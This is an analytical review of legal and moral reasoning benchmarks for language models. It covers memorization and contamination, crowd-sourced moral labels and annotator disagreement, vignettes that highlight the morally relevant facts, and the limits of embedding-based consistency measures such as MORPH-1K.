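Gemini 3.8 Flash chose the right holding 74.4% of the time when given only the citation, compared with 20% for guessing, so it seems to have learned a good deal of American case law. But replacing every name and citation lowered the ten models' scores by only 0.5 to 5.7 points.

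Both results can be true because many items can be answered in two ways. One passage in the benchmark discusses the Coast Guard's power to search ships and then cites *United States v. Wright-Barker*. A lawyer who remembers that case can pick its holding without reading the passage, but one who has never heard of it can also get the answer, because only one of the five options mentions searches on the high seas. Changing the case's name prevents only the first method. The drop in score therefore counts only the items the model couldn't answer without its memory, and misses those it remembered but could also answer the second way.

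By Demir's figures, Gemini was right on 74.4% of items with only the citation and on 83.5% without it. It must therefore have been right both ways on at least 57.9% of the items (74.4 + 83.5 − 100), though some of those answers will have been lucky guesses.

The citation-only score probably overstates what the models remember. A name like *United States v. Wright-Barker* suggests a criminal case, which may rule out some options, and Demir did not test the options without any citation. A model that knows a case can also still get it wrong. When Demir replaced the correct holding with one from a different case and added "none of these" as an option, Gemini picked one of the wrong holdings 38% of the time.

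The small loss from changing names does not rule out memorization. Arvin's rewriting altered only about a tenth of each passage, and Demir discarded rewrites that strayed too far from the original, so a model that had memorized a passage could still recognize it from the rest. Demir therefore claims only that the answers do not depend on recognizing the cited case, not that the models had never seen the text.

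This is also why the CaseHOLD results don't contradict the tax study. Any memory of a passage still helps after the case is renamed, because the right answer stays the same. Changing a tax rule can make a remembered answer wrong, so it is a tougher test of dependence on memory, provided the new items are as sound and as hard as the old ones.

### Tests that a model cannot have seen

One remedy is to use only cases decided after the model's training data ends. *VERDICT* (2026), a study of Chinese criminal cases, did this with judgments from after 1 January 2025 and models with earlier training data. It kept only charges and statutory articles that also appear in a benchmark from 2018, so it did not test new kinds of case. Such a test also goes out of date, because a model trained in 2026 may have been trained on the same judgments. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026) used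 recent Strasbourg cases on freedom of expression, but some were decided before the model's training data ended on 31 August 2025.

A low score on recent cases is also hard to interpret, because the law or the mix of disputes may have changed. The date of a judgment is a poor guide to when the facts became public, since a dispute may reach an appeal court years after the lower court's ruling and the press coverage. Only the outcome of a pending case is certain to be missing from the training data.

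Researchers sometimes ask a model to forecast an old case as if it had not been decided yet. *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026) checked whether models that do this rely on later information. Legal cases had the least leakage of the tasks studied, because the models mostly argued from older precedents and the history of the proceedings. But for a 2018 appeal against the US Social Security Administration, one method made a perfectly accurate forecast and supported it with five claims, all of which described the court's decision itself.

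Testing models on invented law avoids the problem of dates. *Can GPT-3 Perform Statutory Reasoning?* (2023) used a program to write statutes that define nonsense words in terms of one another, numbered like sections of the US Code, and asked whether a given subsection applied to a fact. GPT-3 could not have seen these statutes in training, and it struggled even with simple ones. The invented statutes were far simpler than most real ones, and their terms have no ordinary meaning, history or purpose for a court to consider. A high score would show that a model can follow chains of definitions, which is only part of legal reasoning.

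Writing new questions about real law makes it less likely that models have seen the test, while keeping the test close to what lawyers do. *Large Language Models as Tax Attorneys* (2023) used a computer program to generate new multiple-choice problems, and legal experts wrote most of the items in *BenGER* (2026), a test of German law, specifically for that test. The models may well have read the relevant statutes, as lawyers would have. The protection is strongest before publication, because published questions can end up in training data. A program can then generate new ones, but they will follow the same templates.

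Researchers can also keep a test private, as some do when they test whether AI agents obey the law. *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025) points out that outsiders then cannot reproduce the results, and that anyone who tests a commercial model still has to send the questions to its developer's servers. *Theoretical Physics Benchmark (TPBench)* (2025) kept about 50 problems private and usually queried OpenAI's models through a channel that the company does not use for training. Early in the project, however, its researchers had typed some of the problems into the ordinary chat window, and OpenAI does train on those conversations.

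A compromise is to publish half of the items and keep the rest private, as one leaderboard for factual accuracy does. If a model does much better on the public half, it has probably trained on those items or on copies of them. Equal scores are weaker evidence that it hasn't, because both halves may have leaked.

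## Human verdicts used as the right answer in moral benchmarks

A moral benchmark can have wrong answers labeled as correct even if it is new to the model and free of leaks and accidental cues. In court datasets, the label is a tribunal's official decision, which researchers only have to record accurately. Moral cases have no tribunal, so benchmark makers usually ask people what they think.

### Who supplies the answers

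A moral benchmark can take its categories from theory and its labels from a crowd. ETHICS, which Hendrycks and colleagues published in 2021, does this. Its five parts cover commonsense morality, duties, justice, welfare and virtue, and crowdworkers, people who do short tasks online for pay, supplied the labels. In a pair of items quoted in *An Evaluation of GPT-4 on the ETHICS Dataset* (2023), someone paints a room red, using Alex's favorite paint in one and Alex's blood in the other. *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (2026) distinguishes benchmarks that start from moral theories from those that start from what people say about right and wrong, but the two groups can overlap.

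| Benchmark | What counts as the right answer | What a high score would show if nothing else went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Crowdworkers' labels for mostly short, simple cases | The model knows what ordinary people accept in such cases |
| Norm Bank, the training data of a model called Delphi | Crowdworkers' moral judgments, collected on a large scale | The model can predict what similar people would say about a new situation |
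| Scruples and other sets from the Reddit forum "Am I the Asshole?" | The forum's verdict on who was at fault | The model can predict how the forum's voters will react to a story |
| MoralChoice, 1,367 scenarios based on ten rules of common morality | The commonsense action in clear cases, and no single answer in ambiguous ones | The model follows widely shared rules where they settle the matter and is unsure where they don't |
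| Questionnaires from moral psychology | A scoring key based on a psychological theory | The model answers like the people whom the theory rates highly |

The category names can overstate what the items test. In *Is ETHICS about ethics?*, Hancox-Li and Blili-Hamelin (2024) object that the items on duty, labelled "deontology", only test whether a model can apply certain rules. A utilitarian may accept the same rules because following them has the best consequences. Deontology and utilitarianism differ on why a rule counts, which the items don't test. Hancox-Li and Blili-Hamelin also found that knowing what is physically impossible was enough to answer 18% of the deontology items they sampled.

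On the Reddit forum, people describe a conflict they were part of and readers vote on who was in the wrong. The voters hear only one side, as the Strasbourg forecasters did when they had just the applicant's account. If a poster leaves out something damaging, the verdict may be reasonable given the post but unfair to the people involved.

Moral questionnaires are unusual because many of their questions have no right answer. *Evaluating ChatGPT's moral competence in health care-related ethical problems* describes the Moral Competence Test, which has two dilemmas with 12 statements each and builds on Lawrence Kohlberg's theory that moral reasoning develops in stages. *Language Model Moral Competence*, an overview by MINT Lab, a research group at the Australian National University, reports that GPT-4 scored about as high as graduate students on a related questionnaire. The overview also gives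 a reason to doubt that such scores mean the same thing for a model as for a person. The values people endorse in the abstract account for 17% to 38% of the variation in how they judge concrete cases, but the figure was 1% to 10% for GPT-4 and Claude 2.1, both now old.

### What a majority can settle

A court's decision settles what someone is legally entitled to, but a majority's opinion doesn't settle what is moral. If a tribunal rejects a warehouse worker's overtime claim for poor reasons, the worker still has no right to the money unless an appeal succeeds. Likewise, anyone who forecast right-to-counsel decisions under *Betts v. Brady* was forecasting the law, however unfair that precedent was. Forum voters can't make an act wrong by condemning it, and large majorities have approved of slavery. So although a model that contradicts a court label is mistaken about what the court did, contradicting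 a moral label doesn't establish whether the model or the crowd is mistaken.

Predicting people's moral verdicts is useful. A company that wants to know whether an advertisement will offend people needs a forecast of their reactions, including their prejudices. Judging well is a different task because it sometimes requires an answer that most people would reject. Similarly, forecasting how a class will answer a mathematics test requires reproducing the common mistakes that a person taking the test has to avoid.

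LaCroix and Luccioni argue in *Metaethical Perspectives on 'Benchmarking' AI Ethics* (2022) that a benchmark needs a ground truth, so anyone who benchmarks ethics assumes that moral facts exist and that people can know them. If there are no such facts, they conclude, benchmarking ethics is impossible. This conclusion applies when a benchmark's designers present agreement with a named group's opinions as skill in moral reasoning. It is too strong when they claim only to measure that agreement, because doing so requires no moral facts.

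### A high score that rewording reversed

A model can match human verdicts on a benchmark and still be misled by small changes in wording. Albrecht, Kitanidis and colleagues reported in *Despite "super-human" performance, current LLMs are unsuited for decisions about ethics* (2022) that GPT-3, with a new prompting method, beat people on a subset of the commonsense items in ETHICS. The people were experienced crowdworkers, according to *The state of LLM ethical decision-making*, a summary by Imbue, the company where the researchers worked. The researchers easily found small rewordings that misled the model without really changing the meaning. On many of the reworded items, larger models were more confident in the wrong answer than smaller ones. When asked to explain themselves, the models often gave alarming defences of unethical acts.

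People made more errors than GPT-3 on the original items, but their errors were of a different kind, such as misreading a scenario or clicking the wrong button. Users could therefore learn little from the model's higher average score about which cases it would get wrong.

In an earlier test, GPT-3 changed its answer when a scenario was reworded without changing its meaning. In *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025) ran the reverse test, changing the meaning of 30 scenarios while keeping nearly all the words. In one, cutting off an elder's beard "to shame him" became "to shave him". On a scale from −4 (extremely unethical) to 4, people's average rating rose from −2.94 to 0.48, while that of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, went from −3.90 to −3.82. Across the four models tested, the correlation with human ratings was 0.97 to 0.99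 on the original wording and 0.46 to 0.64 on the new one. GPT-3's changed answers and these models' unchanged ones would both make sense if the models were responding mainly to familiar wording.

The human ratings aren't a perfect standard. People gave a clearly favourable score of 1.76 to someone who "helped a man in a wheelchair into a busy intersection". Some of them presumably misread "into" as "across", the word used in the original.

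Newer models do much better. GPT-4 got most of Albrecht, Kitanidis and colleagues' reworded scenarios right, although it classed a spot one inch to the right of the bridge of the nose, where the eye is, as a safe place to poke. *ProMoral-Bench* (Thomas, Shiromani and colleagues, 2026) tested four 2025 models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4, on 200 pairs of ETHICS items that differ by a small edit. In half of the pairs, the edit changes the right answer. With the best prompt for each model, accuracy on ordinary ETHICS items was 92% to 96%. With the prompts least affected by the edits, the edits usually lowered accuracy by 2 to 5 points.

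*Beyond Sycophancy* (2026), which tested models including GPT-5.4, found that two rewordings of a dilemma left a model's most common rating unchanged in only 50% to 75% of cases. But the models ranked the dilemmas in nearly the same order each time, so most of the changes were probably small shifts along the scale. Completely reversing a verdict after a simple rewording seems to be a weakness of older models. However, neither of these newer studies searched for each model's weak spots as Albrecht and colleagues had. ETHICS has also been public for years, so memorization may account for some of the 96%.

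### Performance and competence

In February 2026, Haas and colleagues, a group from Google DeepMind and several universities, published a proposal in *Nature* for testing moral competence, which verdicts alone don't measure. According to UAB Reporter (2026), the news site of co-author Joshua May's university, moral performance is producing morally appropriate outputs, while moral competence is producing them on the basis of the considerations that matter morally. A model that responds to the right considerations should also get unfamiliar cases right, so Haas and colleagues think competence is probably "the best evidence for reliable moral performance at scale".

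Haas and colleagues call the first obstacle the facsimile problem: an answer that imitates moral reasoning can look the same as one that results from it. Language models were trained on the standard dilemmas and the commentary on them. Haas and colleagues therefore want new questions, designed so that a model can't succeed by guessing what the questioner hopes to hear. One of their questions involves artificial insemination and family relationships so complicated that there is no standard verdict to repeat. They also want each scenario repeated in different words and formats, because models have given opposite answers to the same question depending on whether it was multiple choice or open-ended.

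A second difficulty is that many considerations bear on a moral case, and their weight depends on context. Lying to a spouse is usually wrong, but not when the lie protects a surprise party. Telling the lie on a Tuesday instead of a Monday makes no difference. The proposed test varies many details within one scenario, some relevant and some not, and checks whether the model's judgment changes only with the relevant ones.

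This is a better test than counting matching verdicts, but it still needs human labels, because somebody has to decide which details are relevant. The day of the week is easy to rule out, but people disagree about whether having young children, or having damaged the first kidney by drinking, should affect a patient's priority for a donated kidney.

Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues (2026), in *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, provide some evidence that people agree less about reasons than about verdicts. Three people judged each of 500 items drawn from ETHICS, and for some items they also chose the principles behind their judgment from a list of ten, such as harm, honesty and gratitude. Seven language models did the same. The researchers measured how far two sets of principles overlap by dividing the number that both contain by the number that either contains. For commonsense items, the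 average overlap was:

| Who is compared | Overlap in principles |
|---|---|
| Two people | 0.42 |
| A person and a model | 0.35 |
| Two of the three strongest models | 0.69 |

Machidon and colleagues conclude that models agree with people's verdicts while relying on different moral grounds. The first two rows support this only weakly, because a model and a person don't differ in their principles much more than two people do. More strikingly, the third row shows that the strongest models, which came from three companies, gave far more uniform reasons than people did. The principle that a model or a person states may not be what produced the verdict, but a benchmark that records only verdicts would not show this pattern.

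Models can also interpret a situation differently from people and still reach a similar verdict. *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models* (2026) compared people with five models on cases of whistleblowing. The models broadly reproduced the human moral judgments studied, but they saw the whistleblowers as more helpful and less hostile than people did. This difference could matter in cases where the verdict depends on motive.

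The last problem is pluralism, meaning that moral norms vary between cultures and between areas of life. Haas and colleagues do not think a clever test can solve it, and they suggest an international effort to develop evaluations for particular cultures.

### When reasonable people disagree

*Beyond Verdicts* (Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, 2026) surveys 69 papers that test the moral competence of language models. All but one collect verdicts from the models, and 52 (75%) compare the answers with a reference they treat as correct. About half also collect reasons, but none checks whether the reasons a model gives led to its verdict.

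Other critics say that crowdworkers do not represent the people whom AI systems affect. Snoswell and colleagues think better sampling would not be enough. They argue that, outside extreme cases, reasonable people disagree about most complex moral questions, so a benchmark has to combine their judgments. Different methods of combining them give different labels, and the combined labels can be inconsistent even if each person's judgments are consistent.

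Suppose someone said "I'll try to come" to a friend's wedding and then stayed at home because of a mild headache. Three annotators all believe that failing to do what one promised is wrong. The first thinks that the words were a promise and that the person failed to do what they said. The second agrees that the words were a promise, but thinks that getting dressed and reaching the front door counted as trying. The third thinks that the person didn't try, but hadn't promised anything. The annotators therefore vote two to one that the words were a promise, and two to one that the person failed to do what they said. Yet only the first thinks the absence was wrong, so the majority label is "not wrong". A model that matched all three majority labels would contradict the principle that all three annotators accept. Courts with several judges can run into the same problem, but their vote on the result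 is binding anyway.

Snoswell and colleagues would test whether a model is reasonable rather than whether it matches human verdicts. A reasonable agent, in their account, reaches verdicts within an acceptable range, can justify them with adequate reasons, treats similar cases alike, and makes reasonable mistakes. People who disagree with such an agent can still work with it and predict how it will respond to an argument. The proposal's weakness is that the limits of the acceptable range can only be set by human judgment, which it was meant to rely on less.

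The critics therefore haven't found an independent standard, and perhaps there isn't one. Moral philosophers are in much the same position. They routinely test a theory against considered judgments about cases and revise whichever seems less secure, a method John Rawls called reflective equilibrium. People also judge one another's moral sense largely by whether it fits their own across many situations. If that is good enough for choosing a guardian or a judge, agreement with careful people across a wide range of cases should be some evidence of a model's moral sense too. Cosmos Institute's *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?* argues that today's systems are probably better at moral reasoning than the median human. It invites doubters to put their own dilemmas to the best models, but this test also relies on human verdicts because the doubters judge the answers.

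The argument is sound, but it applies only to considered judgments. Crowdworkers who misread a scenario or click the wrong button have not given one, and neither has a forum voter who has heard only one side of a family quarrel. The argument also supports conclusions from low scores better than conclusions from high ones. A model that approves of an act nearly everyone condemns probably has a defect, but a model that condemns it too may have reasoned well or merely learned what people say.

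### How disagreement limits the highest score

Disagreement among annotators puts a ceiling on scores, as disagreement among judges does for court forecasts. If 70% of people would call an act wrong and the label is one person's opinion, a model that knows exactly what most people think will match the label only 70% of the time. Taking the majority of three people helps less than one might expect. If a share p of the population holds the majority view, the chance that a randomly chosen panel of three reaches the same verdict is

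p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

With p = 0.7 this gives 0.78. So even a perfect knowledge of majority opinion would earn only about 78% on such items.

In a study by Machidon and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2 matched the majority label on 88.3% to 88.9% of items, and pairs of annotators agreed with each other 88.1% of the time. These similar figures don't show that the models reached human level, because the first measures agreement with the majority and the second measures agreement between individuals. With three annotators and two possible answers, 88.1% agreement between pairs means that about 18% of items were split two to one. An individual annotator therefore sided with the majority about 94% of the time, partly because the annotator's own vote counts towards it.

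Whether the models could have scored higher depends on what lies behind the split votes. The table assumes that people agree completely on some items and divide in the same proportion on all the others:

| How people divide on disputed items | Share of items that must be disputed | Highest score to expect |
|---|---|---|
| 50 to 50 | 24% | 88% |
| 70 to 30 | 28% | 94% |
| 90 to 10 | 66% | 98% |

In the first case, the three models score as high as any model could, and the differences between them are due to luck. In the last case, they still make avoidable errors on about one item in ten. Three votes per item are too few to distinguish these possibilities, though thirty could. The problem is probably worse for Scruples, where the models that Thomas and colleagues tested reached only 59% to 66% with their best prompts. The task is harder, with five possible answers, but some of the errors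 may be unavoidable for any model because the voters were divided.

Adding annotators would average out careless mistakes but not errors that most of the crowd shares. The philosophers Hancox-Li and Blili-Hamelin relabelled 100 pairs of utilitarianism items from ETHICS and disagreed with the crowd's label on 19. A model that gave their answers would score 81% on that sample, lower than a model that copied the crowd. The philosophers may not have been right, however, because the items ask which of two experiences is more pleasant, and a degree in ethics confers no special authority on that. They also thought that 17% of their utilitarianism sample gave too little context to answer correctly.

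Dropping every item that divides people would avoid a low ceiling on scores, but it would leave only the easy moral questions. Benchmark makers could instead keep the vote counts and ask the model to estimate them. A majority label treats a vote of 51 to 49 the same as one of 99 to 1, so a model that is certain of the majority answer in both cases gets full marks. MINT Lab's overview describes this kind of overconfidence in GPT-4, which had nearly absolute preferences in self-driving car dilemmas where people's preferences were moderate.

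## Moral test cases that point out what matters

The makers of a moral benchmark choose both the cases and the labels, and how they write a case can leave the model with less reasoning to do. Before anyone can weigh the considerations in a situation, they have to notice which facts matter morally, an ability some researchers call moral sensitivity. Whoever writes a moral vignette selects the facts, as a judge does when writing up a case, and usually makes their importance obvious.

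### How a vignette does part of the work

Here is a hypothetical vignette in the usual style:

> Dana discovers that Mark, a fellow supervisor and close friend, has been stealing wages from a warehouse worker by falsifying his timesheets. Should Dana report Mark or stay loyal to him?

A plain account of the same events might read:

> It rained on Friday, and the printer by the loading bay was out of toner, so Dana went to print the rota in Mark's office. The radiator was on and the window was open. A pile of timesheets lay on the desk next to a mug from Tenerife. Samir's timesheet had four hours for last Saturday, in Mark's handwriting. Samir had let Dana in at eight that morning and had helped her unload the last lorry at half past five. Mark came in with two coffees and asked how Dana's daughter had done in her swimming test. He had driven Dana to work most days since her car broke down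 in March.

In the short version, the word "stealing" contains a judgment, "loyal" names the competing consideration, and the last sentence offers two options. A reader of the long version has to compare the hours on the timesheet with the hours Samir was there, and to see that the lifts to work matter but the mug doesn't. The long version also leaves room for an innocent explanation that the short version rules out. Mark may record overtime on a separate sheet, so a sensible person would check before accusing anyone.

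*Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025) describes five ways in which writers of moral test cases highlight the morally relevant facts in advance. They keep only details with obvious moral weight, use loaded verbs such as "steal" or "save", end with a forced choice, and cut anything eye-catching but irrelevant. Finally, because people in ordinary conversation are expected to mention things for a reason, even a neutral detail in a three-sentence story looks important.

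Almost all of the 69 papers that Snoswell and colleagues surveyed test models on cases that already point out the relevant facts. By their count, only one paper had models pick the relevant facts out of a raw stream of information, and only three tested whether a model notices that it needs to know more.

### Published cases and cluttered new ones

Kilov and colleagues ran two experiments to test whether such cases make models look better than they are. In both, six language models and a group of lay people advised the main character in each of 12 vignettes. They listed up to five morally relevant features, divided 100 points among them by importance, explained why each mattered, recommended an action, and named any further information that would help.

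The vignettes in Experiment 1 came from four published sources. One was the well-known Heinz dilemma, about a man who cannot afford the drug that might save his wife. For Experiment 2, the researchers took 30 stories from an unpublished collection and had GPT-4o remove morally loaded language and surround the relevant facts with irrelevant detail. An expert in moral philosophy then picked the best 12. In one, Carlos remembers a childhood trip to a busy store on the second Friday of the month, when his sister put a pack of gum in her pocket and their mother paid for the other groceries. The word "steal" does not appear. Experiment 2 also included answers from professional philosophers.

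Other people then compared the answers, 590 of them in Experiment 1 and 586 in Experiment 2. Each assessor saw two answers to the same vignette and chose the better one on each of the five tasks. To turn these choices into a ranking, the researchers used the Bradley–Terry model, which works much like chess ratings. It gives each system a strength, chosen so that the gaps between strengths fit the record of who beat whom as closely as possible. Lay people have a strength of 0. A system with strength s then beats them with probability

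1 / (1 + e^(−s))

A strength of 0.4 therefore means winning about 60% of the time. The table converts the published strengths for the first task, finding the relevant features, into the chance of beating the lay answer. "Even" means the difference was not statistically significant.

| System | Experiment 1: published vignettes | Experiment 2: new, cluttered vignettes |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58% | Even |
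| OpenAI o1 | 56% | Even |
| DeepSeek V3 | 54% | 47% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 53% | 41% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | Even | 45% |
| Llama 3.3 | Even | Even |
| Philosophers | Not included | Even |

In Experiment 1, no model did significantly worse than lay people on any of the five tasks, and GPT-4o did better on four. In Experiment 2, three models did significantly worse than lay people at finding the relevant features, and two of those three, Claude and Gemini, also did worse at weighing them. On the later tasks, no model differed significantly from lay people in giving reasons or reaching a conclusion, and Gemini was better at naming missing information. The philosophers did no better than lay people on any task.

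Kilov and colleagues call this a striking reversal and conclude that current tests may substantially overestimate moral reasoning. The change is more modest than that sounds. The largest reported drop was Claude's, from winning about 53% of comparisons to about 41%.

### What changed besides the clutter

MINT Lab, where most of the team works, describes the two experiments as "something like a natural experiment". That would require the two sets of vignettes to differ mainly in how they present the moral facts. The new vignettes were plainer in wording and more cluttered, but they were also unfamiliar to the models and asked more open questions. Ten of the 12 published vignettes ask about a particular action, such as whether Margaret should drive an hour to surprise her mother, while only four of the new ones do. A model that had memorized commentary on the Heinz dilemma could have done worse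 in Experiment 2 even if the clutter didn't distract it.

The assessors also lived mostly in different countries, with 69% in the United States or Canada in Experiment 1 and 73% in the United Kingdom in Experiment 2. Kilov and colleagues acknowledge that assessors may have responded to an answer's style rather than its content, and British and North American readers may prefer different styles.

The term "lay people" also needs qualifying. Four to six people answered each vignette, and the researchers entered only the best answer, preferring the one with the most extensive and persuasive justifications. They took the first answer from each model. The models in Experiment 1 therefore did about as well as roughly the best of five people, which is more impressive than matching an average person. Losing to that answer in Experiment 2 also does not show that a model is worse than most people.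 Because the ranking measures each model's strength relative to these selected answers, better human answers in Experiment 2 would have lowered all the models' strengths at once.

The philosophers' result has a similar limit. For each vignette, the researchers chose the best of three philosophers' answers, and members of the public judged it. Philosophical training may improve moral reasoning in ways that such assessors do not notice or value.

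Twelve answers per system is also a small basis for a ranking, however many people judge them. On average, 72% to 73% of assessors agreed with the majority on a given comparison. Kilov and colleagues confirmed that this is better than chance, but if eight assessors chose by coin toss, about 64% would agree with the majority on average.

GPT-4o rewrote the new vignettes and then took the test. It was not among the three models that fell behind, possibly because it found its own clutter easier to ignore. All six models date from 2024 or early 2025, so the results do not cover current systems.

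Each new vignette began as an ordinary story, so the researchers could have made a cleaner comparison by giving the same models and assessors both the original and the rewritten version. Any difference would then have come from the rewriting rather than from novelty or a change of audience.

### A thousand cases with noise added

*A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (Kilov, Yanik Guyot and colleagues, July 2026), by a team with several of the same members, takes a step in this direction. It compares each model's answer to a clean case with its answer to the same case surrounded by noise. If the noise is morally irrelevant, a sensitive model should list the same features both times. The test needs no human answers or model judge, because nobody has to decide whether either list is correct.

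The MORPH-1K benchmark has 1,000 cases written by GPT-5.4. They cover five areas of moral concern, such as care and loyalty, in settings from family life to the treatment of outsiders. In the sample case, the Patel family meets every New Year to divide up the care of its older members. Anika wants to pay an agency instead, partly because the ritual tends to push the same women into unpaid work.

The researchers added three kinds of noise. The first was a short story with a pleasant, unpleasant or neutral mood, placed before the case. These stories came from *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, which found that such stories can shift a model's verdicts. The second was irrelevant detail inside the case, such as a ticking clock in the Patels' living room. The third was an unrelated conversation between a user and a chatbot, placed before the question.

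To compare two lists of features, the researchers used an embedding model, which converts a piece of text into a long list of numbers so that texts with related meanings get similar numbers. Cosine similarity measures how closely two such lists point in the same direction. It is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. For each feature in one list, the researchers found the most similar feature in the other and then averaged these best matches:

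similarity of A to B = average, over all features in A, of the cosine with the closest feature in B

They calculated this in both directions. They also needed a threshold, because even unrelated texts of the same kind get fairly high scores. For each model, they formed 500 pairs of answers, each from two cases with different moral themes and settings, and used the average similarity within pairs as the threshold. A score no higher than this threshold is no evidence that the model tracked the same moral content.

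| Model | Floor, from unrelated cases | Average similarity, clean and noisy versions of the same case |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.60 | 0.86 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.60 | 0.85 |
| Grok 4.20 | 0.61 | 0.85 |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 0.69 | 0.85 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.57 | 0.85 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.58 | 0.83 |
| GLM 5.1 | 0.64 | 0.82 |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 0.63 | 0.80 |

All eight models stayed well above their floors under every kind of noise, but the number of features they listed changed significantly in 34 of the 40 combinations of model and noise. Kilov and colleagues interpret this as a change in format, since a model can split one consideration into two items or merge two into one. They concede that some of the changes may be moral ones that their measure is too coarse to detect.

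### Can text similarity detect an omission?

An average over a whole list is a poor way to detect one missing item. Suppose a model lists ten features for the clean Patel case and loses one of them in the noisy version, the unfair burden on the women. If the other nine still match at 0.87 and the lost one has nothing closer than 0.60, the similarity is

(9 × 0.87 + 0.60) / 10 = 0.843

With nothing lost, the score would be 0.87. The difference of 0.027 is about the size of the variation between cases, which had a standard deviation of 0.02 to 0.05. A model that lost five of the ten features would still score 0.735, above the highest floor in the table. The loss would not show up in the calculation in the other direction, because that calculation starts from the features that remain.

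The researchers also merged three answers to each version before comparing them, so a consideration counts as found even if a model mentioned it in only one of its three noisy answers. Someone asking for advice would usually get just one answer.

The floor is an undemanding standard because it only rules out answers as different as those to two unrelated stories. It would be more useful to compare against the similarity between two separate sets of answers to the same clean case. If that similarity were 0.86, the noise would have made almost no difference to Claude's answers, whereas a figure of 0.95 would mean the noise had some effect on them. Kilov and colleagues do not report this figure, though they could estimate it from repeated answers.

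A check with a very small model, Qwen2.5 0.5B, showed that the measure can detect failure. The model scored at or below the average floor under several kinds of noise. But its answers go badly wrong, so the check doesn't show whether the measure would detect a capable model missing one important fact.

Another weakness of embeddings is that they respond strongly to wording. In *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, Frias (2026) found that an instruction to "withhold the study drug" from patients with chest tightness had a similarity of 0.96 to the opposite instruction, to administer it. A system that used such scores to flag changes in meaning did no better than chance at detecting conditions deleted from instructions. In *Focus On Facts*, Adeola (2026) gave a small embedding model a passage, a faithful rewrite, and a near-copy with one false fact. The model rated the near-copy closer to the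 original in 99.6% of 8,327 cases.

Neither result transfers directly to MORPH-1K. Frias used small sets of examples, and the two best embedding models tested could usually tell reversals from paraphrases when the amount of shared wording was equal. Adeola's model was tiny, and the faithful rewrites were about five times as long as the originals. But larger models have trouble too. In *SAGE*, Goel, Lee and Ramchandran (2025) altered documents and checked whether five leading embedding models ranked superficial edits as closest to the original, then a summary, then edits that changed the meaning. The best model got the whole order right in 32% of cases. A simple count of shared words was better than any of the five at tracking how much text had been removed or inserted. None of these studies tested the embedding model that MORPH-1K uses, but they give reason to suspect that "Anika owes her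 father obedience" and "Anika does not owe her father obedience" would count as a good match.

Checking features one at a time should work better. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026), language models asked to find flaws in notes of medical consultations were fairly good at spotting added or altered facts but close to chance on missing ones. They improved when they first listed the facts from the consultation and then looked for each one in the note, though the better of two such methods still caught only 37% of the notes with omissions. For MORPH-1K, a researcher could take the features that a model lists in all three of its clean answers and report how often each one disappears when noise is added. This would still depend on the clean answers being good, and it would not detect features that the model always misses.

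### What the two studies support together

MORPH-1K presents its results as more optimistic, but they don't necessarily overturn the earlier finding, because the two studies changed their cases in different ways. MORPH-1K adds noise around a case but keeps the original wording, which is like adding the rain, the mug and the radiator to the short warehouse vignette while keeping the word "stealing". Even the noisy version of the Patel story ends by asking whether respecting family structures is an obligation or whether loyalty can mean revising inherited roles, which states two of the main considerations outright. The researchers had also instructed GPT-5.4 to write cases with a clear moral tension, and then favoured those that scored highest for moral vocabulary.

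Some of the added details may also be relevant. The noisy version makes Anika a nurse, which could reasonably affect how a family divides the care of its older members. Two experts checked 30 of the altered cases and agreed almost completely that the additions did not matter, but a model that mentioned Anika's job would not be making an obvious mistake.

Kilov and colleagues point out that a model would also pass if it gave the same generic list for every version of a case. They rely on earlier studies for evidence that models pick out the right features in clean cases. Those studies mostly tested older models on other cases, and one of them, Experiment 1, used published vignettes that the models may have memorized.

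When a case states its moral considerations openly, models from early 2026 still list broadly similar ones despite a good deal of distraction, so clutter alone is unlikely to throw them off completely. Some models from 2024 and 2025 did worse than selected human answers on new cases that left more of those considerations for the reader to infer, but the study's design cannot separate the possible reasons. Neither study tested recent models on accounts like the longer warehouse story, where nobody has named the wrong or asked a question. Until someone does, a high score on ordinary vignettes is evidence that a model can work with moral facts that an author has pointed out, but only weak evidence that it would find them unaided.

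## Irrelevant wording and the limits of consistency

A verdict should change when the reasons for it change and otherwise stay the same. An invariance test checks the second requirement by changing something that gives no reason for a different answer and seeing whether the answer changes. Hu and colleagues changed details such as the defendant's sex in Chinese criminal cases, and MORPH-1K did the same with the features that models list. A researcher could test a moral verdict by putting a story about a smelly railway station before the question of whether Dana should report Mark. If the model then becomes more lenient towards Mark, something other than the case has influenced it.

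### Unrelated stories before a moral question

Some psychological experiments suggest that people are more helpful near a pleasant smell, such as cinnamon rolls. *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* looked for a similar effect in language models. The study used 30 short stories from a psychological database: ten pleasant, ten neutral and ten unpleasant. In one unpleasant story, a drunk man at a station grabs the reader's sleeve. The researchers left out extreme events, such as a death in the family, because grief might excuse someone from ordinary duties.

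Each story came before a MoralChoice scenario, joined to it by the word "Later", and the model had to choose between two actions. The researchers read off the probability that the model assigned to each answer, so random variation between runs did not affect the result. The table shows how far that probability moved on average, in percentage points:

| Model | Ambiguous cases, neutral story | Ambiguous cases, unpleasant story | Clear cases, neutral story | Clear cases, unpleasant story |
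|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 14.6 | 16.3 | 1.5 | 3.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 15.4 | 16.4 | 21.8 | 30.7 |
| Qwen3 4B | 20.2 | 20.4 | 1.9 | 5.1 |
| GPT-4.1 | 10.2 | 11.4 | 0.3 | 1.4 |

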